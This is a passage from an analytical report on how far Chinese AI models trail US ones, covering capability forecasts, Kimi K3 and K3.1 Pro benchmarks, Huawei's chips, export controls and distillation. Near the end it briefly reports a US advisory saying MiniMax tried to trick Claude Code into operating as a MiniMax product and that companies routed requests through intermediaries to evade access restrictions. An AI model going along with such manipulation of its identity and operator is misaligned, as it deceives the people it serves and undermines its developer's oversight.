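The lines eventually cross if the trailing rate is higher but not if it is lower, so a small change in either rate can change the forecast from a specific date to no crossing at all.

scaling01's rates on the ECI show how fine the margin is. Anthropic has been gaining 25 points a year, or 18.1 without its restricted Mythos Preview model. Z.ai has been gaining 16.2, OpenAI 14.3 and Moonshot 13.8. Imagine a developer that starts at K3's level, 4.5 points below Fable 5, and improves at Z.ai's rate. Against a frontier moving at OpenAI's rate, it would catch up in a little over two years. Against one moving at Anthropic's lower rate, it would fall behind by almost two more points every year. These rates come from a handful of models each, so the data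 cannot reliably tell the two cases apart.

The ECI forecast also assumes that progress is linear on both sides, so it could miss an acceleration in China. K3 scored above the Chinese trend on both indexes, which could mean an acceleration or one unusually good release.

scaling01 used S-shaped curves for the Artificial Analysis index because its scores cannot exceed 100. The forecast depends on Chinese developers continuing to improve faster than US ones, as they have since about the autumn of 2025. The 100-point limit could explain some of their faster improvement, since a leader near the top has fewer points left to gain. scaling01 checked this by stretching the scale to correct for the limit, and Moonshot and Z.ai still had the fastest peak rates of improvement.

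The other explanations scaling01 considers include distillation, heavy training on the kinds of tasks the index measures, and the advantage of following a leader who has already shown what works. Following a leader and distilling its models mainly help a developer catch up, so the curve may be a fair guide to how soon a Chinese developer gets close but a poor guide to whether it goes ahead. The projected date also varies with how the curves are fitted. The curves for the two countries cross in late 2027, but when scaling01 fitted curves to individual companies, Moonshot's passed Anthropic's in February 2027.

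By October nobody could test this forecast on the scale used to make it. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its index from one version to the next, and K3's score fell from 57 in July to 44 in October as a result.

Parity concerns overall capability, so the ECI is the better of the two guides. It shows a lag of about five months, which fits K3's results in mathematics and hacking much better than six weeks does. The forecast that the lines will never cross is less reliable than the estimate of the lag, because the forecast extends a very small difference in rates indefinitely.

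### Forecasts of reaching a US level

On July 18, two days after K3's launch, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI". *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as writing that a gap of six to eight months had closed to "something approaching a matter of weeks." This was accurate on the Artificial Analysis index, where the lag was five to seven weeks. It was too strong as a claim about frontier AI in general, because K3 was months behind in mathematics and far behind the best US models in hacking.

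Other forecasters estimated when a Chinese or open-weight model would reach a fixed level. Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for large-scale risks, has made two such estimates, the later one apparently just before K3 came out. It used a threshold of 160 on the ECI, the score of Fable 5. scaling01 used 161, the estimated score of Mythos Preview, and extended the trends for China as a whole and for two companies.

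| Forecast | Level | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel, April 2026 | Open model as capable as Mythos | December 15, 2026 | May 2026 to May 2028 |
| Sentinel, mid-2026 | Chinese model at ECI 160 | 73% chance by March 2027 | 65% to 80% |
| scaling01, all Chinese models | ECI 161 | March 7, 2027 | December 2026 to June 2027 |
| scaling01, Moonshot | ECI 161 | December 23, 2026 | November 2026 to February 2027 |
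| scaling01, Z.ai | ECI 161 | December 31, 2026 | October 2026 to April 2027 |

The forecasts are close to one another, although Sentinel relied on judgement and scaling01 on fitted lines. None is a forecast of parity, because Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, and a Chinese model that equalled it in March 2027 would be matching an 11-month-old model.

Dborin, the founder of the AI company Doubleword, made a bolder forecast. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* measures how far open-weight models trailed closed ones on the Artificial Analysis index and predicts the exact day one will reach the frontier.

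Prediction markets and forecasting sites have few comparable forecasts. Metaculus' *How many months ahead of the rest of the world* (2025) asks how large the US lead on each of several benchmarks will be on January 1, 2027. Only 11 forecasters answered, and results on separate benchmarks would not show who leads overall.

### The forecasts against Kimi K3.1 Pro

From late July until late October, Chinese developers released only lighter, cheaper models, while US companies released GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and others. American models took almost all of the top ten places on several rankings. People began to ask whether Chinese models were finished, according to *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026), a commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng.

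Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro on October 23. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with much more computing power spent on the last phase of training, in which the model practised tasks from hundreds of fields by reinforcement learning. The gains were uneven, as independent results collected by Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, make clear:

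| Test by Artificial Analysis | K3 | K3.1 Pro | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office tasks (GDPval-AA, Elo) | 1534 | 1846 | 1866 |
| Business software tasks (AutomationBench-AA, %) | 58 | 73 | 70 |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, %) | 47 | 52 | 61 |
| Research physics (CritPt, %) | 23 | 25 | 32 |
| Intelligence Index | 44 | 55 | 58 |

K3.1 Pro scored 67%, up from K3's 13%, on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests how well an agent programs through a command line. Its score on a test of finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 58% to 95%, even though Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its training. On questions that mainly require knowledge and reasoning, it improved by only a few points and remained well behind Opus 5.5.

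In Moonshot's own figures, K3.1 Pro is far behind two leading US models in science. It scored 38.1% on Terminal-Bench Science, compared with 63.3% for Opus 5.5 and 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. On a coding test by the data company Surge AI, which requires agents to navigate unfamiliar systems and notice hidden risks, K3.1 Pro solved 16.7% of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra 31.1% and Opus 5.5 45.6%. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon solved 16.1%, so the best Chinese model was level with a model from one of the three leading US developers on that test.

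#### How long the near-tie lasted

K3.1 Pro came closer to parity than any earlier Chinese model on the Artificial Analysis index. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that the model scored 55 points, above Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, which all scored 53, and below only Opus 5.5, which scored 58. The gap between the best open-weight and closed models had fallen from 12 points to 3.

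Six weeks later the gap had returned to its earlier size. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on December 4. Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 in the meantime. Anyone who had extrapolated the trend from the October figure would have expected a Chinese lead within weeks.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) avoids the problem of changing versions by using the Progress Index, a scale that Artificial Analysis designed for comparisons over time. Raschka measured each open-weight model's lag as the number of days from the release of the first public closed model to reach the same score to the publication of the open model's weights. DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind, K3 95 days and K3.1 Pro 64 days. The lag has not declined steadily, however. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was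 only 71 days behind in the summer of 2024, before the lag grew again.

K3's 95-day lag is about twice the lag that scaling01 had found on the same firm's Intelligence Index. Raschka dates K3 from the release of its weights, which Moonshot had promised for 11 days after the launch, but this explains only a small part of the difference. The choice of date matters more for K3.1 Pro, which customers could use through Moonshot's service from October 23, 52 days after the equivalent US model, Fable 5.1, came out.

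Dborin had predicted that an open-weight model would be at the frontier on December 3. On that date, K3.1 Pro scored 337 and Fable 5.2 scored 368. The Chinese model was 93 days behind, so the prediction failed. Dborin had assumed the lag would keep shrinking, but it rises and falls with each side's release dates.

Sentinel's forecasts have done better. Raschka's figures imply that K3.1 Pro overtook Fable 5, because Fable 5.1 was the first closed model to reach 337. Moonshot took about four and a half months to pass what had been the best public model in June, which is faster than scaling01's trend for Moonshot implied. If K3.1 Pro also ranks above Fable 5 on the ECI, a Chinese model has already reached Sentinel's threshold of 160, months before the deadline.

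K3.1 Pro may fall short on the ECI. It would need to score 4.5 points higher than K3's preliminary score, and it improved least on the kinds of test that had pulled K3's score down. A 73% chance of a Chinese model drawing level by March 2027 still looks reasonable, or perhaps a little low, since Moonshot, Alibaba, Z.ai and DeepSeek all have time for another release.

The trailing models in Raschka's comparison are all open-weight, so 93 days is the lag of the best open Chinese model, and the best Chinese model overall could be closer. On Surge AI's coding test, however, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max only matched K3.1 Pro's 16.7%.

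### Whether unreleased US models make the true lag longer

All these lags are measured between public models. More than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that both companies hold models far more powerful than any they have released and have struggled to make them safe enough for the public (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, November 24). Some employees want the strongest models kept for internal use, and some want training to stop.

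Such accounts are hard to check, but some of the models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. Chinese developers have shown nothing comparable, and K3's weak result on FrontierMath suggests that the hidden gap is especially wide in mathematics.

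However, a powerful unreleased model does not by itself lengthen the backward-looking lag, which depends only on when a US developer first had a model as good as K3.1 Pro. Fable 5.1 became public at the start of September. If Anthropic's staff had used it for six weeks before that, as they had with Mythos Preview, K3.1 Pro's lag on December 3 would grow from three months to about four and a half. But Moonshot's staff must also have had K3.1 Pro before its release, so the lag changes only by the difference between the two companies' release delays.

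The unreleased models make a much bigger difference to the forward-looking lag. If a Chinese developer reached Fable 5.2's level next spring, it would have caught up with the public frontier of December 2026, but the unreleased models Mills describes were already beyond that level.

Cloutier and colleagues tested whether the lag of Chinese models had shrunk because US companies were spending longer on safety checks before release. After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, it released the public version, Fable 5, about 114 days later. Two cases are weak evidence, but they give no sign that US companies had begun to hold models back for longer by the summer of 2026. The smaller lag therefore probably reflects a real gain by Chinese developers.

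scaling01 had made a stronger claim in July: that K3 seemed close only because Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back Fable 5.1 and GPT-6, and that nobody would talk of catching up once those models were out. Both appeared in September. By late October, K3.1 Pro had outscored them on the Artificial Analysis index, although both solved nearly twice as much of Surge AI's coding test. The US releases restored the lead for less than two months on one measure and kept it on others.

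Public models may become a worse guide to how good the best US models are. An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that new safety requirements could slow the company's releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even if that put it at a disadvantage. If the companies keep their best models internal, a Chinese model could match every public US model, which would count as parity under most of the forecasts above, and still be far behind the internal ones.

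### Forecasts of a Chinese lead

Far fewer people have forecast that a Chinese developer will take the lead. scaling01's curves for the Artificial Analysis index project this, but scaling01 does not believe them. In one of Anthropic's two published scenarios for 2028, Chinese companies catch up with the United States and even overtake it after Washington fails to close loopholes in their access to compute. Anthropic did not say how likely this is, and presented it as part of an argument for tighter controls on its own competitors.

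Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC in January 2026 that Chinese models might be only months behind, but that Chinese companies had not yet shown they could produce a breakthrough that went beyond the frontier.

The history that Cloutier and colleagues trace supports the distinction. They divide progress into three eras, each of which began when a US developer introduced something new, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the model that began each one. This took eight and a half months in the era of reasoning models. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the time halves with each era, but the pattern is less regular than that, because GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests and open models needed six months to pass it. Even a perfect halving would only shorten the lag, from about five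 months to two and a half and then to just over one. To take the lead, a Chinese company would have to begin an era itself.

There are some signs that a Chinese developer could reach the frontier. According to 佘, Moonshot attributes K3's improvement to its own changes in architecture, including a new optimiser and new forms of attention, which a model uses to relate the words in a text to one another. By Moonshot's figures, K3.1 Pro leads on SWE-Marathon, a test of very long coding tasks, with 51.7 points to 46.3 for Opus 5.5 and 42.5 for GPT-6 Astra. So far these advances have made Moonshot's models better at tasks that US models could already do.

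All the trend lines also assume that Chinese developers can get enough computing power to stay on them. The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs* notes that, about a week before K3, SemiAnalysis had called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier." K3 made that judgment look premature. One of Sentinel's forecasters still regards a physical shortage of chips as the main thing that could stop the trend, which would otherwise bring Chinese models to Fable's level.

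## Huawei's chips and the compute open to Chinese developers

Huawei, the telecoms and electronics group that designs the Ascend line of AI chips, is China's best prospect of ending the chip shortage with its own products. In September 2025 its rotating chairman, Eric Xu, promised to release a new chip every year and double the computing power each time, according to InnovationAus' *Huawei hypes long-range chip plans in challenge to Nvidia*. China Economic Review's *Huawei unveils three-year AI chip roadmap* gives the original dates: early 2026 for the Ascend 950PR, late 2026 for the 950DT, late 2027 for the 960 and late 2028 for the 970. A year after Xu's announcement, Huawei moved part of the plan forward. The 960DT, a version for training models, should now arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026).

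In Epoch AI's *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) conclude that this roadmap will "almost certainly not" bring Huawei level with Nvidia before 2030. They expect Huawei to produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026.

### Where the factor of 25 comes from

An AI chip combines logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, with memory that feeds them data. Huawei's Ascend 950 can perform 2 quadrillion operations a second on four-bit numbers, a coarse format that saves computation, while Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion. On eight-bit numbers the 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, so Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips about four years behind. But the 950DT roughly equals the H100 in memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between memory and logic. At an assumed price of $20,000, it offers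 as much bandwidth per dollar as the B300.

Huawei also makes fewer chips. Epoch AI's central estimates for 2026 are:

| | Chips | Average chip, in H100 equivalents | Total, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 1.5 million | 0.6 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia | 5.9 million | 3.9 | 23 million |

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and each has six to seven times the computing power. Even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's margins of error, the total computing power of Huawei's output is 6% of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes higher production, with Huawei making two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027, but still puts its computing power at 4% of Nvidia's in the first year and 2% in the second.

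Each country also has other chip designers. In China, Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, according to congressional testimony by Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution. In the US, Google has its own chips, called TPUs. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, by Epoch AI's count, more than twice what Huawei will produce in the whole year.

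#### Networking and software

These totals measure the chips' theoretical arithmetic capacity. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, which do no useful work while they wait for data from one another. Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 chips, and a "SuperPoD" due in late 2026 will link 8,192, whereas Nvidia's standard unit links 72.

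Huawei's larger chip count is less impressive than it looks because the chips are not as well connected. All 72 chips in Nvidia's unit can exchange data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot do this for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in layers, with 64 chips to a rack, 16 racks to a pod and eight pods to the full system. Neighbouring chips communicate quickly, but traffic between distant ones must share links that may be congested. The design suits models such as DeepSeek's, which divide their parameters among many "experts" and use only a few for each token. The experts can sit on different chips and exchange short messages. Epoch AI considers large systems Huawei's most competitive area, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge how well a full SuperPoD performs.

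Software widens the gap, because CANN, the set of tools for programming Huawei's chips, is much less developed than CUDA, Nvidia's mature equivalent. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they could not complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia. The software may be easier to fix than the hardware. Chinese developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have a strong reason to find and report CANN's faults, and Huawei designed the 950 to be easier for CUDA programmers to use.

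### What the controls hold back

US-led controls keep extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits, out of China. SMIC, which manufactures Huawei's chips, has to use older machines and expose the same layer several times, which is slower, costs more and spoils more chips. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, while the one Taiwan's TSMC uses for Nvidia's new Rubin chips fits 224 million. SMIC's next process should increase transistor density by only about 20%, so most of Huawei's promised gains must come from putting more dies in each chip or from making larger dies, which are more likely to contain a defect.

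The other shortage is in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies placed next to the logic. Chinese companies bought about 13 million stacks before US controls on HBM took effect around the end of 2024. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. Of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year, only about 240,000 will contain Chinese-made HBM. Another 510,000 depend on stockpiled or smuggled stacks. The other 750,000 use a slower type of memory, which is adequate for reading a user's prompt but poorly suited to generating the reply.

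Chan thinks China's main bottleneck in the near term is factory capacity for advanced chips, not memory. Epoch AI's figures suggest that the importance of each changes over time. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia would have 73 times as much usable memory in 2026 and get 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, giving it almost 200 times as much computing power overall. By 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage should fall to 11 times while its advantage in computing power per gigabyte rises to nine times, for an overall advantage of about 100 times. More Chinese memory would help Huawei a great deal, but it would still be limited by what SMIC can make.

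#### Projections to 2030 and 2031

With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), Huawei would produce about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Smuggling in another ten times that much memory would cost more than $40 billion and raise Huawei's output to only 11% of Nvidia's. For 2030, Epoch AI roughly estimates that Huawei would produce 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents, using optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

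Epoch AI also doesn't expect Huawei's individual chips to catch up. It projects that, on paper, Nvidia's advantage per chip will grow from about seven times to 17.5 times in 2027, and that Huawei will stay three to four years behind until at least 2030. After Huawei had accelerated its roadmap, which by then included a sevenfold improvement over two generations, Somala and Bye still put the lag at around four years.

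Huawei's long-term plan is to stack one logic die on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. The first Ascend chip to use it is due in 2030. By 2031 Huawei hopes to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by stacking two layers made with SMIC's much coarser process. China can still import most of the tools for bonding the layers, but defects make large stacks difficult to produce. At a defect rate that leaves 70% of phone-sized dies usable, only 12% of dies the size of a large AI chip would work. A stack needs two good dies, so about half of the phone-sized stacks and about 1% of the large ones would work, before counting bonding failures. Nvidia plans to ship stacked chips with denser layers in 2028.

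The forecast could be wrong if China developed its own extreme-ultraviolet machines sooner than expected. Chan cites a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype, though commercial use is probably still years away.

### Nvidia chips bought, smuggled and rented

Chinese developers have sources of compute besides Huawei. A study by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put the total of chips made in China, bought legally, smuggled in and rented abroad at 4.6 million H100 equivalents in October 2026, according to ServerNews. The study projected 8.8 million in 2027, with US-designed chips providing about 65% of the total.

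In January 2026, the United States again made it possible for Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under licence, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). Exporters must show that US customers will not face shortages, and the chips must pass independent testing in the United States. According to the Institute for Progress, the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, an Nvidia chip that also needed a licence. On its original schedule, Huawei would not have had a chip to match the H200 until the end of 2027.

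Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute at that time. Legal purchases and Chinese production would then have supplied the other 1.3 million or so.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be enough power to run about a million H100s, if each uses about 1.4 kilowatts including its share of the server, network and cooling. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the chips in China could be equivalent to more than a million H100s.

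Customs records are part of the evidence that chips are being smuggled into China. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion leaving for China. Countries' trade figures often differ, and the category includes ordinary servers, so Nanos and colleagues also looked at prices. Shipments linked to Malaysia and Indonesia averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, which they argue only AI servers cost. Customs records don't show the final buyer, but in *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) traced restricted chips to Chinese universities and to an importer with $4.6 billion in purchases.

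**Rented chips.** The Institute for Progress study estimated that Chinese companies rent about 1 million H100 equivalents of compute abroad in 2026 and projected 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Renting was legal when US officials began reviewing it in August 2026. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice. The Commerce Department restricted such rentals in November, a few weeks after the projection came out, so the projection is probably too high now. The 2026 figure is also uncertain. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives a range of 670,000 to 9 million, with the true number likely near the bottom.

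The gap in compute between the countries is much smaller than the gap between Huawei and Nvidia, because Chinese companies can also get foreign chips through rentals, smuggling and licensed H200 sales. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese companies, including rented chips. If Washington allows rentals through large US cloud companies, the US advantage would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to between three and five times by 2030. If it strictly limits rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences, the 2027 advantage would double from six times to 12. By 2030 it could then be between five and 17 times, depending mostly on how many chips China makes itself.

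### How long a shortage of compute should delay a developer

Better methods steadily reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, so a developer with less compute should be able to do later what a richer one does now. Suppose the leader has R times as much compute and the amount needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of a each year. The delay in years is then

T = log R / log a

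If the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls threefold a year, a developer with a tenth of the compute should lag by log 10 / log 3, or about 2.1 years.

The threefold annual rate is close to the estimate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, or fell 2.8-fold a year. The Institute for Progress study puts US training compute at 16 times China's. Making up a 16-fold gap takes four halvings of eight months each, so the predicted lag is 32 months. The same study estimates the actual lag at about six and a half months.

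The formula is too pessimistic because it holds compute fixed. Chinese compute should almost double in 2027, and the leader's supply is growing quickly too. If both sides double their compute every year while methods improve threefold, each side gains a factor of six a year, so log 6 replaces log 3 in the formula. The table gives the predicted lag in months, with log 3 and with log 6, for the main estimates of the gap.

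| Estimate of the US advantage | Ratio | Better methods only | Compute also doubles yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhodium Group, 2030, looser controls and high Chinese production | 3 | 12 | 7 |
| Rhodium Group, 2027, before stricter controls | 6 | 20 | 12 |
| Rhodium Group, 2027, stricter controls | 12 | 27 | 17 |
| Institute for Progress, training compute | 16 | 30 | 19 |
| Epoch AI, Nvidia's output against Huawei's, 2026 | 25 | 35 | 22 |

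Even when growth in compute is included, the 16-fold gap implies a lag of 19 months for a developer gaining sixfold a year, almost three times the actual lag of six and a half months. In six and a half months, that developer would improve by a factor of about 2.6, so something else must make up for the remaining factor of six.

Faster progress in methods cannot plausibly explain all of it. With no growth in compute, the amount needed for a fixed capability would have to fall about 170-fold a year for a 16-fold gap to produce a lag of six and a half months. A better explanation is that the formula treats the two developers as doing the same work. The leader runs the experiments that fail, while a follower can start with the approaches that succeeded. Distillation also helps the follower.

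The gap in compute between leading US and Chinese developers may also differ from the gap between the two countries. Three or more US developers share the American total and use much of it to serve customers, while China's smaller total is split among dozens of developers. A Chinese company could narrow the gap for a single model by putting most of its chips into it, but would have to give up other research or paying users.

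The present lag could understate the future one, because developers trained the Chinese models of 2026 partly on rented or smuggled Nvidia chips, and Huawei could still draw on its stockpile of foreign memory. If those sources shrink, the effect will appear in later models. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the lag may grow to as much as nine months. That would be a setback, but the lag would still be much shorter than the formula predicts.

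### Whether efficiency and electricity can make up the shortfall

Chinese developers have worked to do more with fewer chips. Chan describes their use of mixture-of-experts models, forms of attention that need less computation, and quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking to work with four-bit numbers from the start. Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, credits Chinese developers with cutting attention calculations by a factor of ten. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026), Burke says they found these methods because they could not simply add more compute.

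The tenfold saving applies only to attention, which dominates a model's computation mainly when texts are long. A tenfold saving on the whole computation would more than cover the missing factor of six. Chinese developers also need to save more than US developers, who keep many of their methods secret and are pursuing low-precision formats too. Chinese companies often publish their methods, so an American developer can read DeepSeek's technical report and apply the same idea to a larger stock of chips. This means published methods help a Chinese developer keep up but don't give it a lasting advantage.

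Osmonbekov also cites Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of the AI measurement company Larridin, whose data suggest that Chinese models handle about 75% of companies' engineering tasks "reasonably well" at a fifth of the cost of US ones. This is a strong reason to buy them but weaker evidence of how close Chinese developers are to the frontier, because US models keep their advantage on the most complex tasks, and prices depend on profit margins as well as compute.

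Electricity is China's clearest advantage. China has several times the generating capacity of the United States, according to *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China* (Adamson, Khan and colleagues), and *Escape Velocity* (Futurum Group) argues that power is a problem for the United States but not for China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) also rates China ahead in energy, but it rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in chips and cloud computing.

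Plentiful power lets China run Huawei's less efficient systems at a tolerable cost, but it cannot make up for a shortage of chips or memory. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Power would matter more if chips became plentiful in China, or if US companies had chips sitting idle for lack of a grid connection.

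### What leading requires

The savings that keep a follower close mostly disappear at the frontier, where a developer has no leader to copy. Feith argues in a Hudson Institute piece that scale is increasingly an advantage at the frontier. Reinforcement learning, which produced most of Moonshot's advance from K3 to K3.1 Pro, requires more compute because the model has to generate a great many attempts.

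Chinese developers are also limited by money. Chan notes that Alibaba planned to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Chan thinks the United States would have a decisive advantage in a race to general AI that depended only on compute, but doubts that Chinese policymakers are running that race, because they care more about efficient models and using AI across the economy.

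A Chinese developer that releases an open-weight model can reach many users without owning the chips that serve them, because anyone can host the model. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, points out that US chips and cloud services are helping Chinese models to spread. But other companies can charge for running the model, so the developer loses revenue that could have paid for its next one.

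The least certain part of the argument is about AI that does AI research, where a company with more chips can run more copies of its model. According to Rhodium Group, Anthropic and others believe that fully automated research may be near and could give the leader a decisive advantage, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and others expect it to be another step in normal development.

The effect of automation on a follower's lag depends largely on whether the leader's discoveries spread. Suppose automation raised the yearly improvement in methods from threefold to ninefold. If followers could copy every advance at once, the first version of the formula would give half the lag for any given ratio, because log 9 is twice log 3. If the leader kept its advances secret and followers continued at threefold, a 16-fold advantage in compute would be equivalent to a 48-fold advantage after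 one year and a 144-fold advantage after two, so a Chinese developer could match public models and then fall behind again even if it lost no chips.

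## Distillation and the US restrictions of autumn 2026

The observed lag between Chinese developers and the frontier is roughly half a year, while compute alone would imply about a year and a half. Distillation is one of the most likely reasons for the difference. In the autumn of 2026, US developers tried to stop distillation, and the US government moved to restrict the rented chips that some Chinese companies depended on.

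### How a developer learns from a stronger model

To distil a stronger model, a developer starts with a list of questions, usually hard ones in fields where its own model is weak. It sends them to the stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers. Where possible, it also collects the reasoning behind each answer, because a model learns more from a worked solution than from the result alone. It filters out bad answers, for example by running code on test cases, and trains its own model, the student, on the rest.

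For a question x and a stored answer made up of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, this training reduces the quantity

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to each token of the teacher's answer, given the question and the tokens before it. A token that the student considered 90% likely adds only 0.1 to the total, while one that it considered 10% likely adds 2.3. Training therefore changes the student most at the steps where it would have gone a different way from the teacher.

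The teacher can also grade the student's work. The student writes several answers to a question, and reinforcement learning makes the highly graded ones more likely. R1's training in mathematics and coding needed problems that a program could check, but a strong model can also grade essays, advice and other work that a program can't.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. Suppose a model solves a type of problem once in 1,000 attempts. With R1's method, it writes 16 answers at a time, and about 98% of those groups contain no correct answer. All 16 answers then earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from them. A single correct solution from a teacher gives it something to learn at every step.

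AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) presents a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and describes several cases in detail. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with GPT-4o mini and assembled 10,750 bilingual examples to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese, which they refined and scored before using it to train smaller Qwen models. In 2026, a team from Shanghai Jiao Tong and the food-delivery company Meituan used GPT-4o's plans for dividing programming work among several agents to train a smaller model to divide the work itself.

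These were published research projects, so they are better evidence of how distillation works than of how Chinese companies train their best models. Distillation also requires a capable base model, which takes a lot of compute to train, and the student model learns only selected skills from its teacher.

### The September advisory

On September 8, 2026, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the six companies extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

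According to the agencies, the companies got around US developers' regional restrictions by sending requests through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide where a request comes from. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams, and their software switched to another route when a provider blocked one. MiniMax also used Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to develop its own software and tried to trick it into operating as if it were a MiniMax product.

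Distillation is not illegal, and the agencies accept that it is a legitimate technique. They object to unauthorised access and broken terms of use. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict building competing models with their models' outputs.

The agencies' claim that distillation is the "critical core" of the six companies' development is harder to accept. They infer it from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. But ten billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train R1's base model. Distilled answers could not have replaced that base model, though they could matter much more in the later stages of training, where R1 needed only about 800,000 examples.

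Some of the dates are also wrong or loosely stated. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled 12 US models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. One of the 12 is GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, almost seven months after R1, so it could have helped only with later updates. The agencies also say Moonshot extracted significant amounts of data from Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been public for 37 days when Moonshot announced K3, so unless Moonshot had earlier access, Fable 5's answers could have contributed only to the last part of K3's training.

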